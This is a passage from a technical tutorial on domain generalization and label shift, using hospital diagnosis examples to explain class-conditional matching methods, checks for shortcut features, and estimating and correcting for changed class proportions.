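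On the original coloured digits, ordinary training had a test accuracy of 10%, IRMv1 23% and the new method 63%, compared with 74% for a model trained without the colour association. Part of the difference between IRMv1 and the new method came from the optimizer. With an *augmented Lagrangian*, which accumulates the remaining violation of the constraint during training and so avoids the need for an enormous penalty weight, IRMv1 reached 66% and the new method 65%. In a second version of the digits, both had accuracies of about 90%, but the test loss was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for the new method. IRMv1 still used the colour, which was not apparent from its accuracy. On two collections of natural photographs, neither method significantly improved on ordinary training.

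All of this assumes equal class proportions, as Huh and Baidya state. The correct log likelihood ratio for the hospital test averages 0.79 among the sick and −1.03 among the healthy in both hospitals, so it satisfies the full condition. The practical version fails:

Hospital A: 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 1.03 = 0.91

Hospital B: 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 1.03 = 1.01

If we enforce equality anyway and minimize the two hospitals' total loss, the log-odds for a positive and a negative test differ by 2.66 instead of 3.04. This distorts the likelihood ratios, so changing the intercept cannot fix it. Averaging f(X) separately within each class before comparing the hospitals avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

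### Kernel distances within each class

To compare whole distributions, one can use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(h, h′), a measure of similarity between two representations. A common choice is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a single class in environments a and b,

MMD² = (average similarity within a) + (average similarity within b) − 2 × (average similarity between a and b)

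With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example with scores of ±1 in one hospital and 0 in the other, the distance with σ = 1 is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.35, even though the means are equal. Class-conditional matching calculates the distance for each class and pair of environments and adds the results to the loss.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, developed an early version. A kernel implicitly maps each example to a long list of features, and the average of these lists, the *mean embedding*, characterizes the distribution. Their first penalty is the variance of the mean embeddings across environments, calculated for each class and summed over classes:

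Σ_y (1/m) Σ_e ‖μ_{e,y} − μ̄_y‖²

where m is the number of environments, μ_{e,y} is the mean embedding of class y in environment e, and μ̄_y is its average over environments. With two environments this is a quarter of the summed MMD².

Classes with few examples make these estimates noisy, so the method adds a second penalty. It averages the class-conditional distributions within each environment, weighting all classes equally, and compares the averages between environments. The test's average positive rate is (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% in both hospitals, so the second penalty does not penalize it.

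The extra term helps most with differences that affect all classes alike. If hospital B's camera brightens every image equally, the shifts in the two classes add up while their sampling errors partly cancel, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. But the class-by-class term is still needed, because the extra term alone cannot detect the difference in scanner use. After equal weighting, the difference among the sick cancels the difference among the healthy, so each hospital uses the portable scanner for 50% of its patients.

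Li and colleagues combine both penalties with a measure of how well the representation separates the classes. A single matrix calculation then gives the best linear transformation of the kernel features, without iterative training. Of the six methods they compared, theirs was the most accurate in 9 of 10 tasks on each of two image collections, though the features came from networks that are now more than a decade old. The method also needs a matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples, which has 4 million entries for 2,000 patients and 10 billion for 100,000. With a neural network, one calculates the distances in small batches instead.

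### Environment classifiers for each class

The adversarial approach trains a separate network for each class to predict the environment from Φ(X). It also trains Φ to make these predictions fail while still predicting the label. If even the best possible environment classifier does no better than chance within every class, the class-conditional distributions of Φ(X) match across environments.

As in the within-class test for prior shift, always answering "A" is right for 83% of sick patients, so the environment classifier can be accurate without using Φ. Weighting the environments equally within each class lowers chance accuracy to 50%. A classifier given only the test result then stays at 50%, while one given the choice of scanner reaches 65% in either class.

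An environment classifier needs no kernel and can find complicated differences in images or text. However, the guarantee assumes that the classifier is optimal. If it trains too slowly or has too little capacity, it may fail to tell the environments apart even when the distributions differ. A better check is to freeze Φ after training and repeat the within-class test with a new environment classifier.

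### Gaussian approximations

*Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) replaces adversarial training with a probabilistic model. An encoder maps an image and its label to a Gaussian distribution over representations, and a penalty pulls these distributions towards the same reference distribution in every environment. A separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the image, which helps keep the encoder from discarding all information about it.

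The true label isn't available when the model is in use, so another network predicts it first, and the encoder and final classifier both receive that prediction. The matching result also requires the Gaussian approximations to be exact. The usual reference is one standard Gaussian for all classes. If every example matched it perfectly, the representation would contain no information about the label, and the final prediction would depend entirely on the initial one. The method therefore has to balance the reconstruction against the penalty.

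### A training loop

The following loop uses kernel distances and works for any number of classes. Validation and test patients from each hospital should be set aside before it starts.

1. Draw the same number of patients, such as 10, from every class in every environment, without repeating a patient within the batch. If an environment has fewer than 10 patients of a class, take them all.
2. Calculate h = Φ(x) for each patient. Set the kernel width σ to the median distance between pairs of representations in the batch.
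3. Average the cross-entropy loss within each class of each environment, then average these values. All classes now count equally, so do not apply class weights again.
4. For each class y and each pair of environments a and b with at least two patients of that class, calculate D_y(a,b) = K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab. K_aa is the average kernel value over pairs of *different* patients in a, K_bb is the same for b, and K_ab is the average over pairs with one patient from each.
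5. Average D_y(a,b) over all available pairs and classes, giving less weight to pairs in which one environment has very few patients of the class.
6. Add λ times this average to the prediction loss and update Φ and the classifier with one gradient step. Start with λ = 0 and raise it gradually, so that the representation first learns to predict the label.
7. Every few hundred steps, calculate the matching penalty and the error in each class on validation patients. Stop when neither improves.

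Step 1 uses balanced batches because a random batch of 20 patients from hospital B has a 39% chance of containing fewer than two sick patients, too few to calculate the distance in step 4. Step 2 closes a loophole like the one in IRMv1. With a fixed kernel width, the network could shrink all its representations until every similarity was close to 1, making the distance vanish without matching the distributions.

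Step 4 leaves out each patient's similarity to themselves because including it would make matched distributions look different in small samples. The same problem affects squared differences in class means. Suppose a batch contains 10 sick patients from hospital A and 2 from hospital B. The true squared difference in their use of the portable scanner is 0.09, but sampling noise adds 0.14 on average. A network can reduce this noise by making all patients of a class look alike, whether or not the hospitals match. The estimate in step 4 equals the true distance on average, so it is sometimes negative. Replacing negative values with zero would bias it upward again.

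If memory limits the batch size, the loop can store representations of other patients from recent batches and include them in the comparison as constants. This doesn't help when a hospital has only five sick patients in total. Repeating those five adds no information, and a flexible network could match them by memorizing them.

A clinic with only healthy patients can still take part in the matching for the healthy class, but its patients can't be reweighted to 50% sick. It is better left out of the prediction loss, because the model could lower that loss by learning to recognize the clinic.

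### Costs and results

| Method | What a zero penalty ensures | Main requirements and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class means, including Chen and Bühlmann's penalty | Equal means within each class | Labels from two or more environments; very cheap |
| Huh and Baidya's practical rule | Equal averages of output times label | Equal class proportions; more environments than shortcut dimensions; very cheap |
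| Kernel distance in batches | Equal distributions within each class, given a suitable kernel and enough data | At least two examples per class and environment; a choice of kernel width |
| Li and colleagues' matrix method | Equal means, within each class, of the kernel features it keeps | Similarities between all pairs of training examples |
| Environment classifier for each class | Equal distributions, if the classifier is optimal | Extra networks and careful tuning |
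| Liu and colleagues' Gaussian method | Equal distributions, if the approximations are exact | A decoder for each environment; a guessed label at the time of use |

Kernel distances are a reasonable first choice for a neural network. With 10 hospitals and 10 patients per class from each, a batch has 4,950 pairs of patients to compare in each class, which takes little time compared with processing the images. If a rare class has too few examples to estimate anything more detailed, matching class means is worth trying first.

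Recent results are a reason for caution about all of these methods. Tan and colleagues show that the kind of robustness they want requires the prediction to be independent of the source, given the label. Their 2026 benchmark, in which resampling did better than IRM, also included an adversarial method designed to meet this condition. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.56, compared with 0.57 for both ordinary training and adversarial matching of the overall distribution, and 0.65 for downsampling. It equalled downsampling on notes about substance abuse, but on hate speech its accuracy was 0.45, below that of ordinary training.

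This may reflect a failure to achieve the condition more than a fault in the condition. Tan and colleagues observed gaps between the sources' representations that methods such as MMD did not easily remove. They tried 16 random settings per method and data set, which may be too few for an adversarial method. They did not test class-conditional matching on balanced data, as in the loop above, so it is unknown whether matching improves on balancing alone. Anyone who uses the loop should also run it with λ = 0, which leaves only the balancing.

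### Why matching still needs a correction for class proportions

Even perfect matching leaves the joint distribution of Φ(X) and Y different between hospitals. The test result already has the same distribution within each class at both hospitals, but 45% of the patients in hospital A are sick and test positive, compared with 9% in hospital B. Luo and Ren showed in 2024 that no representation can equalize the joint distributions under prior shift, so this limit also applies to class-conditional matching.

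They also prove that matching within classes and matching overall exclude each other, unless the class-conditional distributions are so alike that the representation loses information about the label. With two classes, this follows from subtracting the overall distributions. If the distributions within each class match, then

P_A(Φ) − P_B(Φ) = (π_A − π_B) · [P(Φ|Y=1) − P(Φ|Y=0)]

When the prevalences differ, the left side is zero only if the sick and the healthy have identical representations. Adding an overall matching penalty to a class-conditional one, as some methods do, therefore pushes the model towards a useless representation.

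How much the remaining difference matters depends on how much the classes overlap. Luo and Ren show that if the classes do not overlap in the matched representation, one classifier can be perfect in both environments. If they do overlap, every classifier makes errors in both, possibly at different rates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees a stable joint distribution only when the class proportions also stay the same. When the proportions change, they expect P(Y|Φ) to change little if Φ is strongly related to the label. That is reasonable for clear digits, but the probability of disease given a positive hospital test falls from 75% to 25%.

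Luo and Ren prove that matching and class weights are sufficient together. To make hospital A represent hospital B, each sick patient in A gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy patient gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If Φ has the same distribution within each class in both hospitals, the weighted joint distribution of Φ and the label in A equals the joint distribution in B. Every classifier based on Φ therefore has the same expected loss in both, so the same classifier is optimal. For example, diagnosing every positive result as disease has a weighted error of 28% in hospital A, the same as its error in hospital B.

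One can also correct the predictions after training. Liu and colleagues multiply the predicted probability of each class by that class's share in the environment, divided by its share in the pooled training data. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, without balancing the classes, gives a 56.25% probability of disease after a positive test. The pooled prevalence is 30%, so for hospital B the formula gives

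Sick: 0.5625 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.1875

Healthy: 0.4375 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.5625

These add up to 0.75 instead of 1, and dividing by 0.75 gives the correct 25% for the sick. The same calculation for hospital A gives 75%. The published formula omits this division because it assumes that the overall distributions of Φ also match, which is impossible here. If the model was trained on balanced classes, as in the loop above, the denominators are 0.5 instead of the pooled shares.

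## Check whether matching has kept the right features

A zero matching penalty means only that, within each class, Φ(X) has the same distribution across the training hospitals. Φ may still rely on a shortcut, or matching may have removed useful evidence, which a correction for class proportions cannot restore.

### When the sick differ from one hospital to the next

Class-conditional matching assumes that the sick patients in one hospital resemble the sick patients in another. Suppose a test is positive in 95% of late-stage patients and 75% of early-stage ones. If three quarters of the sick patients in hospital A are at a late stage, but only a quarter of those in hospital B are, then 90% of sick patients test positive in A and 80% in B. Matching penalizes the test for this difference, even though the test works equally well in both hospitals at each stage.

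*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows that matching can also replace the useful feature with a misleading one. In the paper's model, every image comes from an *object*, such as a particular patient, and the object determines the stable features. If environments contain different kinds of objects within the same class, the distribution of stable features in that class differs between environments. The stable features then violate the matching condition, and more data does not help.

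The counterexample can be described in medical terms. Patients are sick if their severity is at least 0. Each hospital's machine adds a fixed offset to the severity, and the model receives both the reading and the offset. All values are spread evenly over the ranges shown.

| Hospital | Offset | Severity of the sick | Severity of the healthy | Reading for the sick | Reading for the healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
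| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The readings match perfectly within each class, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training patient correctly. In the new hospital, the same threshold misses 75% of sick patients, so accuracy is 62.5% if half the patients are sick. Subtracting the offset from the reading would give the right diagnosis everywhere, but the result fails the matching test because sick patients differ in severity between the training hospitals.

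The example works only because the difference in severity happens to cancel the difference between the machines exactly. If severity had the same distribution within each class, the offsets would shift the readings and the penalty would detect them. Mahajan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their objection therefore applies where the environment affects the stable features other than through the label, which Wang and Veitch's anticausal structure rules out. Hospitals that see different stages of a disease violate that assumption. If the records include the stage, matching within each stage instead makes the test pass.

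### The slab experiment

Mahajan and colleagues also tested matching on simulated data with two features. The first is a simple shortcut, positive for one class and negative for the other. The second has a range split into seven bands, called slabs, that alternate between the classes, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. In one training environment, the shortcut always separates the classes. In the other, uninformative values replace the shortcut in 10% of examples, and in the test environment they replace it in every example. A model that used only the slabs could reach 90% accuracy in the test environment.

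| Method | Accuracy in the noisier training environment | Accuracy in the test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 57.6% |
| Kernel distance within each class | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Environment classifier conditioned on the class | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| Covariance matching within each class | 96.0% | 64.7% |
| Matching pairs from the same slab | 97.8% | 77.8% |

The test accuracies had standard deviations of 2.5 to 6.6 points over ten runs, so none of the three class-conditional methods clearly improved on ordinary training. In this experiment, the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every environment, so the previous argument cannot explain the failure. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the simple shortcut first and keeps it because the shortcut can also satisfy the matching condition.

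However, exact matching would have excluded the shortcut. Within a class, let C be the distribution of the features when the shortcut is informative and N the distribution when it is not. One training environment has distribution C and the other has 0.9C + 0.1N. If Φ(X) has the same distribution in both, it must also have the same distribution under C and N. The test environment has distribution N, so the error rate in each class would be the same there as in training.

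The trained networks therefore did not match the distributions exactly, and the penalty weight is a likely reason. The researchers tuned it on validation data from the training environments, where the shortcut predicts very well. For all three class-conditional methods, they ended up with the smallest candidate weight. The experiment is better evidence against that way of tuning than against the matching condition.

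### Matching pairs that share an object

If the same patient visits both hospitals in the severity example, the two readings differ by 1, but the reading minus the offset stays the same. Penalizing differences within such pairs would rule out the raw reading but allow the true severity. Which hospital usually sees the more severe cases doesn't matter, because each comparison involves a single patient.

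Mahajan and colleagues address variation within a class by adding a *perfect-match* penalty to the prediction loss. The penalty is the average distance between the representations of two inputs that come from the same object in different environments. In the slab experiment, they treated examples from the same slab as sharing an object, which required knowing the stable feature in advance.

Real hospitals rarely scan the same patient on two machines. Artificially altered copies of an image can serve as pairs, but only for changes that someone knows how to simulate, such as rotation. For other cases the paper proposes MatchDG, which guesses the pairs:

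1. Pair each example with a random example of the same class from another environment.
2. Train a representation that places these pairs closer together than examples of different classes.
3. Replace each partner with the nearest example of the same class from another environment, and repeat.
4. Train the final model with a penalty on the distances within the resulting pairs.

MatchDG assumes that examples of the same class have more similar stable features than examples of different classes. The severity example violates this assumption, because a sick patient with severity 0.1 is closer to a healthy patient at −0.1 than to a sick patient at 3.

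Pairs helped most when they were correct. In one experiment, the model trained on digits rotated by 30 or 45 degrees and was tested on digits at 0 or 90 degrees. Test accuracy was 59.7% with ordinary training, 63.8% with random pairs from the same class, 69.7% with MatchDG and 80.4% with the true pairs.

Results on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays were mixed. The researchers held out each of three collections in turn for testing, and created a shortcut by shifting the images of healthy patients downwards in the training collections only. A version of MatchDG that also used altered copies raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one collection and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On the third it scored 60.6%, slightly below ordinary training at 60.9%, while matching random pairs from the same class lowered accuracy to 55.3%.

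In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026) study what a small, imperfect set of pairs must contain. The set needs *coverage*, meaning that together the pairs differ in every respect the model should ignore. A thousand pairs that differ only in brightness don't help the model learn to ignore rotation. The set also needs *precision*, meaning that the pairs differ little in the useful features.

Their method starts with features from a trained network. It finds the directions in which paired examples differ most and removes them before fitting the classifier. Suppose the differences between paired scans have a variance of 9 in brightness and 1 in the measured number of damaged vessels, and the variance in vessel count comes only from measurement noise. Removing one direction eliminates brightness and keeps the vessel count unchanged. A penalty on differences in prediction would also discourage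 the classifier from using the vessel count, though only a ninth as strongly as it discourages using brightness.

On two image collections, Bai and colleagues' method improved the average accuracy of all eight training objectives they tried, and did better than the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. On a third collection, using pairs that varied the background together with pairs that varied a nearby object worked better than using either kind alone. Their error guarantee assumes a stable P(Y|Φ), so it does not cover prior shift. But the removal step uses no labels and can be followed by a separate correction for class proportions.

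### A shortcut that is equally strong in all training hospitals

Matching can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut's distribution within a class differs between the training environments. Suppose hospitals A and B both use the portable scanner for 80% of their sick patients and 20% of their healthy ones. Within each class, scanner use then has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero however the model uses the scanner.

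With balanced classes, the best rule based on the test and the scanner is to diagnose disease only if the test is positive and the scan came from the portable scanner. Hospital C uses the portable scanner for half of each group, and hospital D reverses the pattern in hospitals A and B.

| Hospital | Portable scans, sick and healthy | Error with the test alone | Error with the test and scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
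| A and B | 80% and 20% | 20% | 17% |
| C | 50% and 50% | 20% | 35% |
| D | 20% and 80% | 20% | 53% |

Variety between the training environments matters more than their number. Adding hospital C to the training data would show that the scanner is an unreliable feature, but adding ten more hospitals with the same habits as A and B would not.

Differences in several shortcuts between environments can also cancel out. In the original scanner example, hospital A uses a portable scanner for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, while hospital B uses one for 50% of each group. Hospital A might also scan 70% of its sick patients and 30% of its healthy ones in the morning, and hospital B 85% and 15%. A score that gives one point for a portable scan and two for a morning scan would then average 2.2 for the sick and 0.8 for the healthy in both hospitals. The score would pass a comparison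 of class means, although both of its components are shortcuts. Comparing the whole distributions would reveal the difference here, as would adding a third hospital with different scanning habits.

### Labels with different errors

Matching uses the recorded label, which may differ from the true one. Suppose hospital A's records are accurate but hospital B records 10% of its healthy patients as sick. If 100 of hospital B's 1,000 patients are sick, it records 190 as sick, including 90 who are healthy. The test is positive for 90 of the sick patients and 27 of the mislabeled healthy ones, or 62% of the 190. In hospital A, it is positive for 90% of the patients recorded as sick. P(X|Y) therefore differs between the hospitals when Y is the recorded label, and matching penalizes the test even though neither the test nor the disease has changed.

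Mahajan and colleagues assume that label errors do not depend on the environment, but under prior shift even that assumption is not enough. If hospital A also records 10% of its healthy patients as sick, its records contain 500 true cases and 50 false ones, and 85% of the patients recorded as sick test positive. The figure in hospital B is still 62%, because false cases make up a larger share of recorded cases where the disease is rare.

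In both versions, 30% of the patients recorded as healthy test positive in each hospital, so the mismatch appears only among those recorded as sick. Milder disease in hospital B could produce the same pattern. An expert can distinguish label errors from milder disease by reviewing a random sample of records from each hospital without seeing the test results, ideally checking the labels against a biopsy or another reliable standard. If the mismatch disappears with the corrected labels, label errors were the cause.

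The review also lets us correct the positive rate. If it shows that 53% of the patients recorded as sick in hospital B really are sick, the positive rate p among the true cases satisfies 0.62 = 0.53p + 0.47 × 0.30, so p ≈ 0.90, the same as in hospital A.

### Causes of the label

In a causal problem, matching removes the features that determine the label. In the earlier example of chemical exposure, 99% of the sick in hospital A had been exposed, compared with 55% in hospital B. Among the healthy, the figures were 81% and 5%. Class-conditional matching therefore treats exposure as a worse shortcut than the scanner, even though the risk of disease given exposure is the same in both hospitals.

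A model that uses both exposure and the test result misdiagnoses 17.6% of patients in hospital A and 6.4% in hospital B. Without exposure, the lowest achievable error rates are 20% and 10%, even with the right class proportions for each hospital. Chen and Bühlmann found that the performance of methods that match the overall feature distribution also depends on the causal direction. In their linear models, such matching has a guarantee when the problem is purely anticausal and the label distribution is stable. If some or all of the features are causes, it does no better than training on the source data alone.

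Known causes should therefore stay out of the matched representation and go directly to the classifier. One can then match symptoms and test results among patients with the same label and exposure. This works here because the test is equally accurate in exposed and unexposed patients.

### Three checks on the trained model

The first check repeats the within-class test on the frozen representation, using patients that neither Φ nor the new environment classifier has seen. If the classifier's accuracy is well above chance, matching has failed, perhaps because the penalty was too weak.

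The same check is also useful on the original findings, such as the test result or an expert's count of damaged vessels. If these findings predict the hospital but Φ does not, matching has removed or distorted something, and someone who knows the data should decide whether it was a shortcut. Small differences are easy to miss. With 100 sick patients from each hospital, the gap between positive rates of 90% and 80% is only about twice its standard error.

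To find shortcuts shared by the training hospitals, researchers can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the others, and measure the error in the one left out. This requires at least three hospitals, because matching needs at least two for training. Researchers should calculate the error separately for sick and healthy patients, because the total error can change with the class proportions even if nothing else does.

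The worst result matters more than the average. For example, suppose hospitals A and B share scanner habits, while the scanner is uninformative at hospital C. When A or B is left out, C is in the training data and matching excludes the scanner, so the error with balanced classes is 20%. When C is left out, the error rises to 35%. The average, 25%, reflects only 5 points of that 15-point increase.

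The third check is to train a second model with the matching weight set to zero and everything else unchanged, including the balanced batches, and then compare the two models on the training hospitals and the held-out hospital.

| Matched model in the training hospitals | Matched model in the hospital left out | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than unmatched | Better than unmatched | Matching removed a shortcut |
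| Worse than unmatched | Worse than unmatched | Matching removed useful evidence, because of disease stages, label errors or a cause of the disease |
| About the same | About the same, and both worse than in training | The training hospitals share a shortcut, or the penalty is too weak |

The environment classifier distinguishes between the two explanations in the last row. If its accuracy stays at chance within each class, the hospitals share the shortcut. If its accuracy is better than chance, the penalty is too weak. Label errors can distort the comparison, so the expert review should come first. In hospital B, with 10% of healthy patients recorded as sick, a rule that classifies every positive as sick appears to miss 38% of sick patients when it really misses 10%.

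### Using matched features to check other models

These checks need labels from the held-out hospital. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, consider a new environment with only unlabelled data. They define *conditionally invariant components* as features that help predict the label and have the same distribution within each class in the training environments and the new one. The test result in the running example is one such feature. They estimate these components with the conditional invariance penalty and use them in three ways.

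The components can be used to detect another model that fails in the new environment. For example, the reference can be the rule that diagnoses disease whenever the test is positive, which is wrong for at most 30% of patients at any prevalence. If a second model diagnoses disease whenever the scan is portable, the two disagree about 32% of patients in hospital A and 68% in hospital D, where half the patients are sick and the scanner pattern is reversed.

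When two diagnoses of sick or healthy disagree for the same patient, one of them is wrong. The reference rule's errors can account for at most 30 percentage points of the disagreement in hospital D, so the scanner model must be wrong for at least 38% of patients there. This calculation doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis for any patient in hospital D.

The scanner model's true error in hospital D is 80%, so the bound is loose. It does not count the patients whom both models misdiagnose, and it gets looser as the reference rule becomes less accurate. A low rate of disagreement does not prove that a model is safe, because two models that rely on the same shortcut would agree.

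A second use concerns *label-flipping features*, whose association with the label reverses in the new environment. Hospitals A and D both use the portable scanner for 50% of patients, so a method that matches the overall distribution finds no difference and may keep the scanner. A diagnosis based on the scanner is wrong for 20% of patients in A and 80% in D. Wu and colleagues show that including conditionally invariant components in the matching can address this failure. In the example, this means comparing the scanner and the test result jointly. In hospital A, 39% of patients have both a positive test and a portable scan, compared with 21% in D, so the reversal can be detected without labels from D.

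We can compare hospitals A and D directly because they have the same prevalence. Prevalence differs between A and B, so the joint distribution would differ even for two perfectly stable tests, and we would have to weight the classes before comparing.

The third use, a training method called the *importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty*, also relies on class weights. It combines the conditional invariance penalty with weights that give each class the same share in training as in the new environment. Wu and colleagues prove guarantees for its error in the new environment, and these also cover shifts that are not purely covariate or purely prior. For example, the scanner habits and the prevalence may both change, as long as some useful features keep their distribution within each class.

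Wu and colleagues report that their experiments support both the new algorithms and the theory. The experiments used simulated data, handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities' faces, tissue images from several hospitals, and pictures in different artistic styles. All three uses still depend on the components staying stable in the new environment. If every training hospital shares the scanner habit, the scanner will pass the penalty as a conditionally invariant component, and a reference model built on it could make a correct model look wrong.

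## Set the class proportions for the place where the model will be used

Even if the model passes these checks and its likelihood ratios hold in every hospital, you still need the class proportions for the place where it will be used to turn those ratios into probabilities. These proportions are often unknown.

### Correcting the predictions

Write P_s for the training data (the source) and P_t for the place of use (the target). Under pure prior shift,

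P_t(y|x) ∝ P_s(y|x) · P_t(y) / P_s(y)

The sign ∝ means we calculate the right-hand side for each class and then divide by the sum over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the old class proportions leaves a quantity proportional to P(x|y), which we then multiply by the new proportions.

Take a new hospital where 2% of the patients are sick. A model trained on hospital A gives a 75% probability of disease after a positive test. For the new hospital:

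Sick: 0.75 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.03

Healthy: 0.25 × 0.98/0.5 = 0.49

The total is 0.52, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.03/0.52, or 5.8%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 healthy patients, 294 also test positive. So 18 of the 312 patients who test positive are sick, which is 5.8%. After a negative test, the probability of disease is 0.3%.

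The correction needs no retraining, so one model can serve many hospitals. With two classes, it adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, here ln(2/98) = −3.89. This can change which patients cross a threshold for treatment, but not how they rank by risk.

As with Liu and colleagues' formula, the denominators must be the proportions after any balancing. If a developer balances hospitals A and B but divides by their pooled prevalence of 30%, the corrected probability after a positive test is 12.5%, more than twice the right figure. A model trained with offsets avoids this error because its output is already the log likelihood ratio, so the developer only has to add the new log prior odds.

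### Estimating the proportions from the positive rate

The new hospital may have thousands of test results but few confirmed diagnoses. If the test's error rates have not changed, the share of positive results is still 0.3 + 0.6π, where π is the prevalence. A positive rate of 31.2% then gives

π = (0.312 − 0.3)/0.6 = 2%

Lipton and colleagues' 2018 method does this for any classifier and any number of classes. It uses a *confusion matrix* C, whose entries are the shares of labelled source examples with each combination of predicted and true class. As Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, summarize it, the estimated weights are C⁻¹u, where u describes the classifier's average output in the target data. With hospital A as the source, this means solving

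0.45·w₁ + 0.15·w₀ = 0.312

0.05·w₁ + 0.35·w₀ = 0.688

The solution is w₁ = 0.04 for the sick and w₀ = 1.96 for the healthy. These are the ratios P_t(y)/P_s(y) used in the correction formula. Multiplying each by P_s(y) = 0.5 gives the target proportions, 2% sick and 98% healthy.

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the sampling error. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the positive rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 2.4 points and could easily be negative. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 4.4%, the predicted risk after a positive test would be 12% instead of 5.8%. For a test that is positive in 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, we would divide by 0.1, which would multiply the error in the positive rate by ten.

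The false alarm rate is also an estimate. If we estimate it from 500 healthy patients in hospital A, its standard error is 2 points, which adds an error of 3.3 points to the prevalence estimate however many unlabelled patients we collect. Confirming the diagnosis of 100 randomly chosen patients in the new hospital would give a prevalence estimate with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the hospital can afford it, confirming the diagnoses in a small random sample is better than collecting a large unlabelled one.

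### Expectation-maximization

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method in 2002. It looks for the class proportions that make the unlabelled data most probable, and it uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions:

1. Start with the class proportions of the training data.
2. Correct every unlabelled patient's probabilities with the formula above, using the current proportions as P_t(y).
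3. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients. The averages are the new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the new hospital, 31.2% of patients have a predicted probability of 75% and 68.8% have 12.5%. The average across patients is 32%, which is the first new estimate of the prevalence. Correcting the original probabilities for a prevalence of 32% gives 59% and 6%, and the average across patients falls to 23%.

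| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated prevalence | 50% | 32% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The estimate approaches 2% slowly because the test is weak and the disease is rare. At round 50 it is still half a percentage point too high but moves by only 0.02 points per round, so a loose stopping rule would end the calculation too early.

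For a test with two outcomes, expectation-maximization gives the same estimate as the confusion matrix whenever the matrix's estimate lies between 0% and 100%. If 29% of results were positive by chance, the confusion matrix would give −1.7%, while expectation-maximization would approach zero.

The advantage is larger when test results are graded. Suppose the laboratory divides the positives into strong ones (60% of the sick and 5% of the healthy) and weak ones (30% of the sick and 25% of the healthy). Counting all positives alike still gives a standard error of 2.4 points for 1,000 patients. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the distinction between strong and weak positives, has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

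### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Expectation-maximization assumes the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose hospital A's model is overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as they should be, so it gives a risk of 90% after a positive test and 2% after a negative one. In the new hospital, the method then converges to a prevalence of 23% instead of the true 2%, and the corrected risk after a positive test is 73% instead of 5.8%. The confusion-matrix method avoids this problem because it uses error rates measured on labelled data.

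*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that expectation-maximization does better than the confusion matrix once the probabilities are calibrated. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calibration step. This step divides the model's score for each class by a number T, adds a constant b_y for the class, and converts the results to probabilities. One fits T and the constants on labelled source data held out from training. For the overconfident model above, setting T to 2 and the constants to zero restores the probabilities of 75% and 12.5%.

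In a 2023 supplement, Sun and colleagues left out calibration on chest X-rays. The version that had to estimate the class proportions then performed much worse than the version given the true ones. Calibration therefore seems to matter mostly for estimating the proportions, and less for the correction that follows.

### When unlabelled data determine the proportions

With two classes, the proportions are identifiable as long as the class-conditional distributions differ. With more classes, they are identifiable only if no class's distribution is a mixture of the others. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of flu patients, 60% of pneumonia patients and 30% of healthy people. A positive rate of 36% could mean 10% flu and no pneumonia, or 20% pneumonia and no flu. More unlabelled patients would not help, but a second test that distinguishes flu from pneumonia would. When the proportions are identifiable,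 the likelihood has a single peak, so the starting point affects only how long the search takes.

All of this assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed. Chen and Bühlmann give an example where it may have changed. A feature equals twice the label plus noise, and its average in the new environment is 3. The label's average may have risen to 1.5, the measuring process may have added 3 to the feature, or the label's average may have risen by 1 and the measuring process added 1. The feature has the same distribution in every case, but the best prediction of the label differs. Similarly, a positive rate of 31.2% could occur because 2% of the patients are sick, or because nobody is sick and the test now gives slightly more false alarms.

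A graded score allows a partial check of whether only the class proportions have changed. If so, the score distribution in the new hospital must be some mixture of the sick and healthy score distributions, and a poor fit is evidence that something else has changed. A yes-or-no test allows almost no such check, because any positive rate between 30% and 90% fits some prevalence.

### A newer estimator

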